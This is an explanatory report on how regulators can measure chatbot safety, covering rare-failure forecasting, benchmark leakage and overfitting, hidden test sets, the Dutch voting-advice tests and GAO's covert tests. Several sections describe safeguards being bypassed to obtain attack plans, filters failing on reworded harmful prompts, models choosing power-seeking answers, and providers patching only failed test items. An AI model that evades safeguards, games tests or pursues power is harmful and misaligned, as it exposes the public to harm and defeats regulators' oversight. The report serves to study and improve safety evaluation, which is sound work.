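Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The team fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over the wider range of settings, 72% were, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders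 of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a tester who can see a model's word probabilities can calculate that in a single pass. But a model can give the same harmful instructions in many other words, so the team ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each prompt and looking for a telltale keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, and in 75% of cases the forecasts were right about whether some prompt would succeed more than half the time. In another test, with 100,000 sets of instructions that a business might give a chatbot, the method predicted how likely the model was to choose power-seeking answers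 to multiple-choice questions.

A regulator cannot assume that the conditions behind these results will hold. Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the prompts standing in for deployment from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt. Ten points are also too few to fit a line with much confidence, and the ten worst prompts in a small sample may come from a different part of the range than the worst in a million. No forecast covered more than a thousandfold increase. The team expected the line to continue to real deployment scale, but Butler and Finelli saw little reason to trust a reliability model at extreme levels just because it works at moderate ones. A failure with its own separate cause, such as a fault in one rarely used language, would not show up in the ten worst prompts.

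A regulator with ordinary customer access can only sample answers, so it cannot directly measure a one-in-a-million chance of failure. It needs at least ten prompts that have each failed at least once before it can fit the line. If no answer fails, it has no data to extrapolate from and must fall back on the 3/*n* bound. The forecast is therefore more useful for warning of failures than for showing that a system is safe.

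### One prompt a thousand times, or a thousand prompts once

Two services can have the same average failure rate of 0.1% but fail in different ways. Suppose one fails at random, on any prompt, once in 1,000 answers, while the other always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. A regulator that tries 1,000 different prompts once each should expect one failure from either service and cannot tell them apart. If it tries a single prompt 1,000 times, the first service has a 63% chance of failing at least once, while the second has a 99.9% chance of showing no failures.

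A provider can find and fix a single bad prompt, but anyone who keeps pressing "regenerate" may get a random failure. To estimate how often ordinary users get a bad answer, the regulator should spread its budget over as many different prompts as it can. Repeating a prompt shows how dangerous that prompt is, which matters more when users may retry.

Counting repeated answers to the same prompt as if they came from different prompts makes a sample look larger than it is. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, a 2026 paper on repeated sampling, collected 9,000 answers per model from 90 prompts. If all 9,000 had been safe, that would have shown an average failure rate below 0.03% on those 90 prompts, but only that fewer than about 3% of prompts in general make the model fail routinely.

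Real models show both patterns. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that on variations of school mathematics problems, a small set of inputs caused failures at disproportionately high rates. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five fairly small open-weight models on 313 plainly harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but 74% at least once when it gave 10,000 answers to each. Wording also mattered. Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia, but the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings raised that chance to 19%. Even 10,000 harmless answers to one wording would therefore have been poor evidence of how the model would respond to another user's wording.

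### Cheaper ways to measure rare failures

Several teams in 2026 worked on how much testing it takes to measure these probabilities. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of the model by altering its internal activity, sample answers from the copy, and correct for the change. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate a failure probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

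They also forecast the worst risk among unseen prompts, using measured probabilities of harm, whereas Jones and colleagues had mostly used fixed sentences. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. The team randomly split 7,725 rewordings of the same 309 questions, so for most "unseen" prompts, the sample included other rewordings of the same question. The unseen set was also only slightly more than twice as large as the sample.

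The method needs the model's weights (the numbers that define it), which providers of closed models do not share. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need the unsafe copy. It gives more of the sampling budget to half-written answers that seem to be heading for a failure, but it also uses the model's internals.

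Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare outputs using only prompts and answers. They keep the prompts with the worst results, generate similar ones, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, four stages reach events with a probability of one in 10,000. With as few as 200 answers, they could estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long replies. Length is easy to score by degrees, but a regulator would need a similar scale for dangerous advice. The prompts were also generated mathematically, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use. A regulator could use the method to help compare two services, but not to predict how many people a service will harm.

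### Which harms a regulator can afford to bound

For a service with 10 million relevant conversations a day, clean tests graded by hand at one minute each would give these bounds:

| Clean tests | Failure rate below | Failures a day still possible | Grading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 500 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 | 5,000 hours |
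| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 | 500,000 hours |

A regulator can feasibly run the tests in the first three rows. They suit mistakes that are fairly common and do limited damage each time, such as wrong opening hours for a public office, invented legal deadlines or insulting replies. Automatic grading makes the fourth row feasible too, but if the grader misses half the failures, every bound doubles.

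A regulator can check for some rare harms with far fewer tests if it tests only the kind of conversation in which they occur. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a user who mentions suicide, a service with 10 million conversations a day has 1,000 of them. Testing 3,000 such conversations without a failure would put the upper bound on failures at about one a day. The regulator would learn more about this kind of harm from those 3,000 well-chosen prompts than from 300,000 general ones. It would need realistic examples to test with, and the provider's records to know how common these conversations are.

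When a single failure would be a disaster, such as giving usable instructions for a biological weapon, no sample of practical size can show that failures are rare enough. Deliberate misuse makes an average failure rate even less useful for such harms. Long tasks by agents are also hard to test because each test takes longer to run and judge, and public conversations are a poor guide to how agents fail.

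Littlewood and Strigini describe one way to work within such limits. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which led them to add separate safety mechanisms. A regulator could likewise require a separate filter behind the chatbot. If the model and the filter each fail once in 1,000 times, they will fail together once in a million times only if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict. A prompt that causes a model to fail may well cause its filter to fail too, so the regulator has to test the two together. Showing a failure rate of one in a million that way takes three million tests without a failure.

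## The Dutch regulator's test of voting advice: what a test list covers

A regulator can choose its prompts well when the harm is narrow and someone has already worked out the right answers. Both conditions held when the Dutch data protection authority, which also coordinates AI supervision in the Netherlands, tested chatbots as voting aids before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025.

Euronews reported that the regulator gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) put the total at 1,500 fictitious profiles and said the regulator asked for the three best matches. Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) reported that 15 parties held seats, so 200 profiles each would make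 3,000, and the two outlets must have counted differently. Firstpost's *Don’t let AI chatbots tell you how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025), citing Politico, reported that the profiles came from validated Dutch voting aids. The regulator compared the chatbots with two such aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, which match a user's views on political statements with the parties' positions.

The chatbots put one of two parties first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025). The far-right PVV came first in about 30% of cases and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in about 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). Security Management reported that four other parties (BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK) almost never came first.

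If each of the 15 parties had the same number of profiles and a chatbot matched them all correctly, these two parties would come first in about 13% of answers. Some confusion between neighbouring parties is excusable, but 56% is more than four times the expected share. Even 1,500 independent answers would give a margin of error of only about 2.5 percentage points, so the number of profiles hardly affects this conclusion. Real voters do not divide evenly among the parties, so 56% is not the share of them who would get such advice.

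The authority could test for this harm fairly thoroughly because parliament has a short list of parties and each party has stated positions. But according to Euronews's description, the test had no profiles for parties that were running but held no seat. The reference answers also involve some judgement, since a voter may care more about a leader's competence than about agreement on policy. There is no such list for safety in general, which China's standard divides into 31 risks and the benchmark SafetyBench into seven categories.

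### The second round covered a different election

The authority tested chatbots again before the municipal elections of 18 March 2026, and NL Times reported its warning that they ignored local parties. *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by the encrypted email company Beeble, gives some figures but is a weak source. According to the post, the authority tested five chatbots, now including Claude, and fewer than 1% of their recommendations named a specific local party. Judging how bad that is would require knowing the share of profiles for which a local party was the best match.

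The regulator could not have found this fault in the first round, because those profiles covered only parties in the national parliament. The second round can't show whether the first fault got better or worse, since the election, the parties and the set of chatbots had all changed. Rerunning some of the October profiles alongside the new ones would have shown this.

The authority had also called on providers to stop people from using their systems as voting guides. There is little public record of what followed. In Bikker and Heerma's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026), a set of parliamentary questions and answers, the interior minister, Heerma, wrote that the October findings had helped prompt talks with providers, but mentioned no commitments from them. Heerma also wrote that no Dutch body had the power to act against AI voting aids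 that failed to inform people reliably, transparently and understandably. The EU's AI Act treats systems used to influence people's votes as high-risk, and the authority wanted AI that gives voting advice to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, according to Security Management. Heerma thought national law still provided too little basis for dealing with general chatbots that people use for voting advice.

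### What a list can leave out

Chatbots' voting advice depends heavily on how the question is asked. IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for* describes a test in which 47 employees of the Dutch broadcaster BNR asked four chatbots to name one party to vote for "if I want the Netherlands to do well". ChatGPT named D66 in three-quarters of cases and Grok usually named the VVD, yet in the authority's test both parties came first much less often than the two leaders. Both results can be right, because setting out a list of views and asking for a quick tip are different uses of a chatbot. The authority's profiles represent only the first. The quick tip also has no reference answer, because people disagree about what is good for the Netherlands.

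A test list can also cover one harm and miss a related one. Before the municipal elections, Dutch media reported that AI voting aids in several towns had recommended parties that were not standing. A test that records the first party a chatbot names would detect that error, but not one where the chatbot names the right party and invents that party's housing policy.

Different groups of users run different risks. In a Dutch survey published by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of respondents aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 8.4% of those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9% of those 55 and over. If the three groups were equally large, the youngest would make up about 55% of the likely users. A test list written for the average voter would therefore give too little weight to young users' questions, such as those about student debt or buying a first home.

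Chatbots did poorly in Hindi in Stanford HAI's news test, which suggests that voting advice needs to be tested in different languages. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reported that chatbots also favoured certain parties when Danes asked for voting advice. That makes it less likely that the Dutch result was peculiar to the Netherlands, but it doesn't show which parties a chatbot would favour when a Dutch voter asks in Turkish.

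Testers can easily overlook conversation length because single questions are much easier to grade. In the BNR test, Gemini changed its advice partly because of the chat history. A voter who has spent half an hour complaining to a chatbot about rents may get different advice from one who opens a new chat, even if both then describe the same views.

Finally, the model may reach people through a product that the regulator never tested. One of the Dutch voting aids, keus.nl, ran on Claude, and its maker took it offline after the criticism. Such a site adds its own instructions to the model, so a test of Claude's own app would not cover it. Heerma warned in answers to Bikker that even very strict instructions left the advice of such aids unreliable.

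The number of answers needed to test every combination grows quickly. Fifteen parties, five chatbots, three languages, two search settings and two conversation lengths make 900 combinations. With 60 answers for each, just enough to put the failure rate below 5% if none fails, the regulator would need 54,000 answers. It could use fewer by picking the language, search setting and length at random for each prompt. Of 3,000 answers, about 1,500 would then come with search and 1,500 without, and the same answers could also be used to compare languages. The regulator would find faults that affect a whole language or setting this way, but could miss one confined to a single combination.

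### The app and the programming interface

Many testers reach a model through its API, the programming interface for software developers, because a script can send it thousands of prompts. Most of the public uses an app or a website, where the provider adds its own instructions, search and moderation. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* measured the difference for one model, GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default for ChatGPT users who weren't logged in.

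The researchers drew 198 questions from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, spreading them evenly over each benchmark's categories. They put every question to the ChatGPT website and to the API, with web search on and off, three times in each setting. That produced 4,812 answers within one week, so model updates had little time to interfere. The share of correct answers, leaving out refusals, was:

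| Benchmark and search setting | API | ChatGPT website |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

A regulator with a pass mark of 85% on SafetyBench would have passed the service with search off and failed it with search on, whether it tested through the website or the API. Chance could explain the gap between the website's two scores, but the API's eight-point fall is harder to attribute to chance. No fixed correction would convert API scores into website scores, because on SafetyBench the API scored higher than the website without search and lower with it. On BBQ, the gap between the two routes was small and could be due to chance.

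Much of the variation came from the model's randomness. On BBQ with search off, two website answers to the same question disagreed 10% of the time, while a website answer and an API answer disagreed 13% of the time. Across all settings, answers from different routes disagreed 14% to 30% more often than two answers from the less consistent route. A regulator that asks each question once through each route would therefore blame the route for many differences that would have appeared anyway.

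The routes differed far more in their sources. With search on, only 4% of the web pages cited for a question appeared in the answers from both routes. For voting advice, this difference in sources could matter more than the scores, because a chatbot that searches the web may repeat whatever campaigners have posted that week. Heerma raised the related danger that people could use disinformation to influence the models.

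The experiment used only one provider's model, single multiple-choice questions and no user accounts, so it can't show how ChatGPT responds to a subscriber whose earlier chats it remembers. It is good evidence that a regulator should test the consumer product directly, but it can't reliably predict how large the difference will be for another provider.

### Do the questions measure the harm?

A test list can cover every relevant subject and still test the wrong thing about each. The correct answer to one SafetyBench question is "Words of neglect, ridicule, or blame". A model that picks this answer has recognised hurtful language but might still use such language with a distressed user. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the quality it is named for.

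One way to check is to edit the questions. The answer should change when an edit changes what the question is about, but not when it changes only the wording. The Dutch authority's main finding resembles such a result, because different profiles should have led to different advice but too often led to the same two parties.

These checks can go wrong too. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, applied them to five safety benchmarks and two small open-weight models, and recorded the faults in their own software. For TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the program could extract an answer from only 44% of one model's replies and marked the rest as wrong. In a later version, the program failed to apply a formatting edit to the questions it scored for TruthfulQA and BBQ, so anyone reading only the results would have concluded, without evidence, that formatting made no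 difference to the models' answers.

BBQ also shows why a regulator needs to know what a good result looks like before running the check. On many benchmarks a competent model's answer should change when the key attribute in the question changes, but on BBQ a fair model's behaviour should stay the same. Li and colleagues point out that unchanged behaviour on BBQ may mean either that the model is fair or that the benchmark is broken, and their measure can't distinguish the two. None of their ten model-benchmark pairs could have been fully confirmed, because they had not yet implemented two of their six checks. Their study is a reason to inspect the raw questions and answers, but it does not show that the five benchmarks are invalid.

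Refusals create a validity problem specific to tests of voting advice. In the BNR test, Copilot refused to recommend a party. A chatbot that always refused would score zero for agreement with StemWijzer, even though it would be doing what the authority had asked of providers. The regulator has to decide before the test whether to measure good advice or the absence of bad advice, and should report refusals separately in either case.

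### How to argue that a list covers enough

Nobody can prove that a test list covers everything, but a regulator can set out its case so that others can challenge it. It should first say whose use the score describes. "Dutch adults who ask a free chatbot, in Dutch, which party fits their views in the month before a parliamentary election" is specific enough to check. Surveys like the University of Amsterdam's help show who these people are, but they record what people expect to do, so providers' records would be better. Heerma had no figures on how often people had consulted the municipal voting aids, and without such figures a regulator cannot weight its results by use.

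The regulator then needs a reason to include each category on the list and a reason for its size. Using equal numbers of profiles per party is a sensible way to find out whether a chatbot neglects small parties. To estimate how many voters get bad advice, the regulator would have to weight the same profiles by how common each kind of voter is among chatbot users. It can report both figures from one set of answers.

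Incidents and complaints can reveal categories that nobody thought of, as the reports of parties that were not standing did in the Dutch towns, but a regulator has to arrange to receive them. Heerma advised political parties that found errors in a voting aid to contact its maker, which may get the error fixed but does not inform the regulator. People are also more likely to complain about harms they notice. A CDA supporter whom a chatbot steers to the PVV may never learn that another party was a better match, so only a test with reference answers is likely to find that fault.

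The regulator can check the list against complaints that arrive after the list is finished. If it takes 100 of these at random and all of them fit an existing category, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of such complaints fall outside the list. If eight do not fit, it can add categories that cover them.

The regulator should publish what its test list leaves out and estimate how common each omission is in real use. If 3% of real use is outside the list and untested, the failure rate across all use could be 3% or more even when the tests find no failures. The next round's budget should therefore go to testing the omissions.

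## Rewritten benchmarks: what changes when the questions are new

A list of test questions becomes less informative the more often a regulator uses it, even if it covers the right users and harms. A provider's score can rise from round to round without the service becoming any safer for someone who asks a new question.

This can happen through leakage, when test questions get into a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined base models, which have had general training but not the tuning that turns them into chatbots. Some could reproduce whole questions and reference answers from public tests. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

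Test scores can also overstate safety without a leak. If the regulator tells a provider which questions on its list the model failed, the provider can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, calls a model's performance on such a list "seemingly safe". Researchers call both problems overfitting, meaning that the model does better on the test than on new questions of the same kind.

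### Two well-known tests, rebuilt

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image-recognition programs against the same test images from two benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions and retested the programs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

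The ranking of the programs hardly changed. The newest programs tended to lose slightly less accuracy than the older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if years of tuning had caused the fall. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. They also built three new ImageNet sets from one pool of photographs. The sets differed only in how readily human labellers had matched each photograph to its label. Average accuracy on the easiest set was 14 points higher than on the hardest, and 2 points higher than on the original test.

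Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, took more care to match difficulty. They wrote 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, to match the public test GSM8k. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.4 new problems, against 4.1 old ones. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 22% of the time, barely better than guessing. Two language models that predated GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

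This time accuracy fell unevenly, by up to 8 points. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time scored almost the same. Uneven drops can change a ranking. One maths model built on Mistral fell from 82.6% to 75.4%, so a rival that scored 80% on both tests would have ranked below it on the original problems but above it on the new ones.

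Leakage seems to explain only part of the drops in score. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers trained on similar problems or released whichever version scored best. The overfitted models could still solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved half of them.

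### Newer results, including safety tests

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports a much larger drop, this time on a safety test of ten filters that screen requests for harmful content. The filter with the best overall score classified 91.0% of public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of newly written ones. The smallest gap among the ten was 6.5 percentage points.

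Young suspects leakage, but the new prompts also differed in kind. Many presented a harmful request as academic research or a business task, and a filter that had never seen the public prompts might also have done worse on these. The new set was small, with only 145 prompts. The filter with the smallest gap also sometimes wrote harmful content when it should have blocked the request, so a small gap does not show that a filter is safe.

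*SSP-Bench* (2026) compared models' results on older, fixed safety tests with their results on newly generated prompts. The average of the older refusal tests predicted models' rankings on the new prompts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.73, but one of those tests had essentially no correlation with the new results. Needless refusals, which China's standard also tests for, remain a problem with new prompts. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% on the new safety prompts but properly answered only 78–84% of harmless borderline questions.

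Leading models also seem to remember old tests. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested models by having them supply a missing part of a test question, such as one of the answer options. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed correctly far less often on new questions than on existing benchmarks. This is evidence that they remember the existing benchmarks, though a model that remembers a question may still be able to answer a new one.

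We therefore have good reason to expect a model's score on an old list of safety prompts to overstate its safety. It is still unclear how much of the difference between scores on old and new prompts comes from overfitting, because Young, unlike Zhang and colleagues, did not match the two sets for difficulty.

### Replacing half the list

Suppose a model gives bad answers to 12% of new questions, so it fails about 120 of the 1,000 questions on a regulator's test. The provider corrects those answers and nothing else. If the regulator then replaces 500 questions at random, the model will pass all 500 old ones and fail about 60 of the new ones. Its score will be about 94%, although it still gives bad answers to 12% of new questions.

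| Share of the list replaced | Expected overall score | Expected score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.8% | 88% |
| 50% | 94% | 88% |
| 80% | 90.4% | 88% |
| 100% | 88% | 88% |

With a pass mark of 90%, the expected score falls below the mark only if the regulator replaces more than 83% of the list. If the regulator replaces half the list each round and the provider corrects the failures afterward, the score will stay at about 94% indefinitely. China's standard requires monthly updates but sets no minimum number of new questions, so a provider could comply and stay in the top row.

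The regulator should therefore report the score on the new questions alone, which in this case is 88% with a margin of error of about three points. A provider that repairs the underlying fault loses nothing, because its score on new questions will rise too. The regulator can still use the old questions to check that promised repairs were made and have lasted, but it should report that result separately.

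A large gap between scores on old and new questions can also reveal this kind of patching, if the regulator chose at random which questions to replace. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) instead replaced the worst 20% or 50% of questions in existing safety tests for models that read images. This is a sensible way to improve a test, but the remaining questions differ from the new ones in quality as well as age.

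### Hidden questions and how much to tell the provider

AILuminate, a safety test from the industry association MLCommons, uses two sets of 12,000 prompts drawn at random from the same pool, one for practice and one hidden (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice set and gives developers the rest on request. It bases the grade on the hidden set and keeps further prompts in reserve to rotate into it.

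The random draw makes the two sets equally hard on average, which Recht and colleagues could not guarantee for their new images. If a service gives bad answers to 5% of prompts, and the prompts are independent, a gap of more than about 0.6 percentage points between the sets is unlikely to be due to chance. It would suggest that the provider had tuned the service to the practice prompts.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, list five ways answers can reach a model, and keeping the questions private prevents only one. The model may still have read the documents a question is based on, or learned the outcome of an event it is supposed to predict. It may also recognise a familiar template in a new question, or find the answer online during the test. To check whether a model relies on familiar templates, Angulo and colleagues advise changing names, numbers and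 irrelevant details in ways chosen before scoring, and reporting results for both the original and the changed questions. A regulator testing a chatbot with web search should also check whether any page the chatbot consulted contains the test.

A provider can even overfit to questions it has never seen by submitting many versions and keeping the one that scores best. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, point to competitions on the website Kaggle, where entries often did worse on a fresh final test than on the hidden test entrants had used for feedback. If the examiner simply reports scores, the number of hidden questions may have to grow in proportion to the number of tests.

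A year later, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) described an examiner who reveals less about the hidden set. The examiner compares the score on the practice set with the score on the hidden set. If the two are close, the provider learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the examiner reports the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget of such reports. Once the budget runs out, the examiner answers no more questions about that hidden set.

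Suppose the examiner runs *m* tests with a budget of *B*, and wants every answer to be within *τ* of the truth with probability at least 1 − *β*. The number of hidden questions needed is then at most of the order of

ln(*m*/*β*)/*τ*² × min(*B*, √(*B* ln(ln(*m*/*β*)/*τ*))).

The number of questions needed depends on the number of tests only through logarithms. With *β* at 5% and the budget unchanged, increasing the number of tests from 100 to 10,000 requires less than twice as many questions. The guarantee holds only while the number of overfitted versions stays below the budget.

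The constants that "of the order of" leaves out are very large. With the theorem's constants, running 100 tests with an error of five percentage points, 95% confidence and a budget of one would require about 5.5 million hidden questions. A regulator can still follow the principle of disclosing little, but it can't use the theorem's formula to set its sample size.

A regulator can get a more practical guarantee by announcing only "pass" or "fail" and stopping at the first pass. Until then the provider hears only "fail", so it could have planned each new version in advance. The chance that at least one of five bad versions passes is therefore at most five times the chance for a single version. With a pass mark of 923 out of 1,000, a service whose true rate is 90% passes less than 1% of the time, so five attempts on the same hidden list would let such a service through less than 5% of the time.

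A provider that is told only that its system failed cannot fix much. The regulator can explain the fault with practice prompts that show the same problem, and publish detailed results for each risk once it has retired the hidden list of prompts.

### Comparing one round with the next

If a model scores 92% in spring and 88% on a new list in autumn, the new questions may just be harder. The three ImageNet sets show how large that effect can be even when careful researchers draw every set from the same pool of material.

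*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends combining stable "anchor" questions with refreshed hidden ones and dating each release. The anchors allow direct comparison between rounds, but they could leak because each use sends them to the provider's servers. Zhang and colleagues had the same worry about testing commercial models, so they held back a few problems. A regulator could hold back some anchors too. If a service later does much better on the used anchors than on the unused ones, the used ones have probably leaked.

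Regulators can also save copies of several open-weight models and run every new list of questions on them. Those models never change, so apart from chance, a change in their scores must come from the questions or the grading. Several models are needed because a harder list lowers some scores more than others. On the new CIFAR-10 images, the best model lost 2.9 points, while one that had scored 85.6% on the original test lost 12.5.

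AILuminate grades services against a reference based on the two best-scoring small open models. A service is "Good" if its rate of bad answers is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, so the same grade may mean different failure rates in different years. MLCommons also requires providers to state that results from withdrawn versions are "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making".

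Changing the grader, like changing the questions, makes scores harder to compare between rounds. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026), a study of a safety leaderboard for robots, recommends recording the grader's version and keeping detailed logs so that a new grader can score old runs. For a chatbot, the regulator only has to store the answers. New laws are harder to deal with because they can require new test categories, which have no earlier scores for comparison. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) describes software that monitors regulation and proposes such categories. The regulator should leave a new category out of the trend until it has been tested in a second round.

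### Secrecy and the right to contest a result

A provider facing a penalty can fairly ask to see the evidence, and questions kept secret may be flawed. Zhang and colleagues began with 2,108 draft problems, but only 1,419 passed a check in which a second person solved each one independently. Those problems were school arithmetic, and people disagree far more about what counts as harmful advice.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that MLCommons' automatic grader wrongly flags many safe answers, but they argue that the effect on grades is smaller because the same bias affects the reference models' scores. MLCommons also keeps the grader's details secret so that providers cannot build a copy into their products and get perfect scores. This may be good enough for a voluntary benchmark, but a regulator should not fine a company based on a grader that the company cannot examine.

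The regulator can avoid much of this conflict by keeping only the questions secret, and only for a time. Before the test, it can publish the harms it will test for, the grading rules, the pass mark and practice prompts from the same pool. Before imposing a penalty, it should show the provider every failed prompt with the answer and the grade, and hear any objections. An independent expert can inspect the remaining questions in confidence.

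Once a regulator shows a provider the questions its service failed, the regulator has to treat the whole list as old for that provider, including the questions it didn't disclose. Suppose the service fails 120 of 1,000 questions and the regulator keeps the other 880 for the next round. The service already gets those 880 right, so it would score close to 100% on them without any repair.

Zhang and colleagues spent about $180,000 on their 1,205 problems, or roughly $150 each, including the quality checks and the experiments on difficulty. At that price, replacing 1,000 questions every quarter would cost about $600,000 a year. A national regulator could probably afford that for a few important harms, but not for every risk on a long list.

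Zhang and colleagues promised to publish their problems by June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models reached 95%. A regulator could set a similar deadline for publishing each list of questions, so that outsiders can check its past decisions once the questions are no longer useful for new ones.

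## The US covert tests of four chatbots: resistance to deliberate misuse

Even a new and secret list of test questions is fixed before the test begins. A person who wants to misuse a chatbot reads each refusal and tries something else, so a test of resistance to misuse has to let the tester do the same. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, covertly tested four chatbots in this way. GAO is not a regulator and cannot order a provider to change its product, but a regulator could use the same method.

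### Four chatbots and two scenarios

Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO to study the malicious use of AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, the investigators talked to experts and then chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. Usage statistics showed that the four most used platforms in April 2026 were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the investigators randomly assigned two to each scenario. GAO reports the results under randomly chosen letters, so readers cannot tell which product gave which answers.

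The investigators' prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. They got around these every time with techniques GAO calls common, and each platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours. Some safeguards acted too late. One provider locked GAO's account only after its chatbot had handed over the information, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), which relays reporting by the news channel MS NOW.

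Because a chatbot can write a confident plan that would never work, GAO also checked whether the plans were feasible. It decided with experts which parts it could verify safely, then used research, surveillance and interviews to check them. One expert commanded a bomb squad at a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Mascaro's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that the site visits revealed some mistakes, including misplaced roads. GAO still concluded that all four platforms had produced feasible attack plans, though this is an expert judgement, since nobody could try the plans out.

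### What the companies replied

Anthropic accepted that someone persistent enough can get harmful answers from a chatbot, but said it could not verify GAO's findings, Mascaro reported. GAO kept the details out of its public report to prevent misuse and shared its findings with companies that asked, according to ABC News.

Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said they had improved their safeguards since the spring. This may well be true, but only another round of testing could confirm it. Testers would need to try new ways of breaking the safeguards, not just repeat the spring prompts.

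SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pointed out that GAO had used a paid US account. It said such accounts carry a "lower risk profile" and have different moderation rules, Raw Story reported. The finding may therefore not apply to free accounts or those opened abroad. The result still matters because an attacker can also pay for a subscription, but the objection is a reason to test several kinds of account.

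### What four successes out of four prove

If GAO's experts were right about the plans, the tests prove that each of the four platforms could be misused for at least one serious harm in spring 2026. One success per platform is enough to show that its safeguards did not hold against every determined user.

One success is very weak evidence of how often such an attempt would work, because a team like GAO's could succeed on its first attempt even if it had only a 5% chance of breaking that platform. Four successes together are stronger evidence. The chance of succeeding on all four platforms is the product of the four separate chances, which cannot exceed the fourth power of their average. For that product to be at least 5%, the average must be at least 47%. So a similar team with similar time would probably succeed about half the time or more, averaged over these four platforms and scenarios.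 This estimate does not apply to ordinary use or to less skilled attackers.

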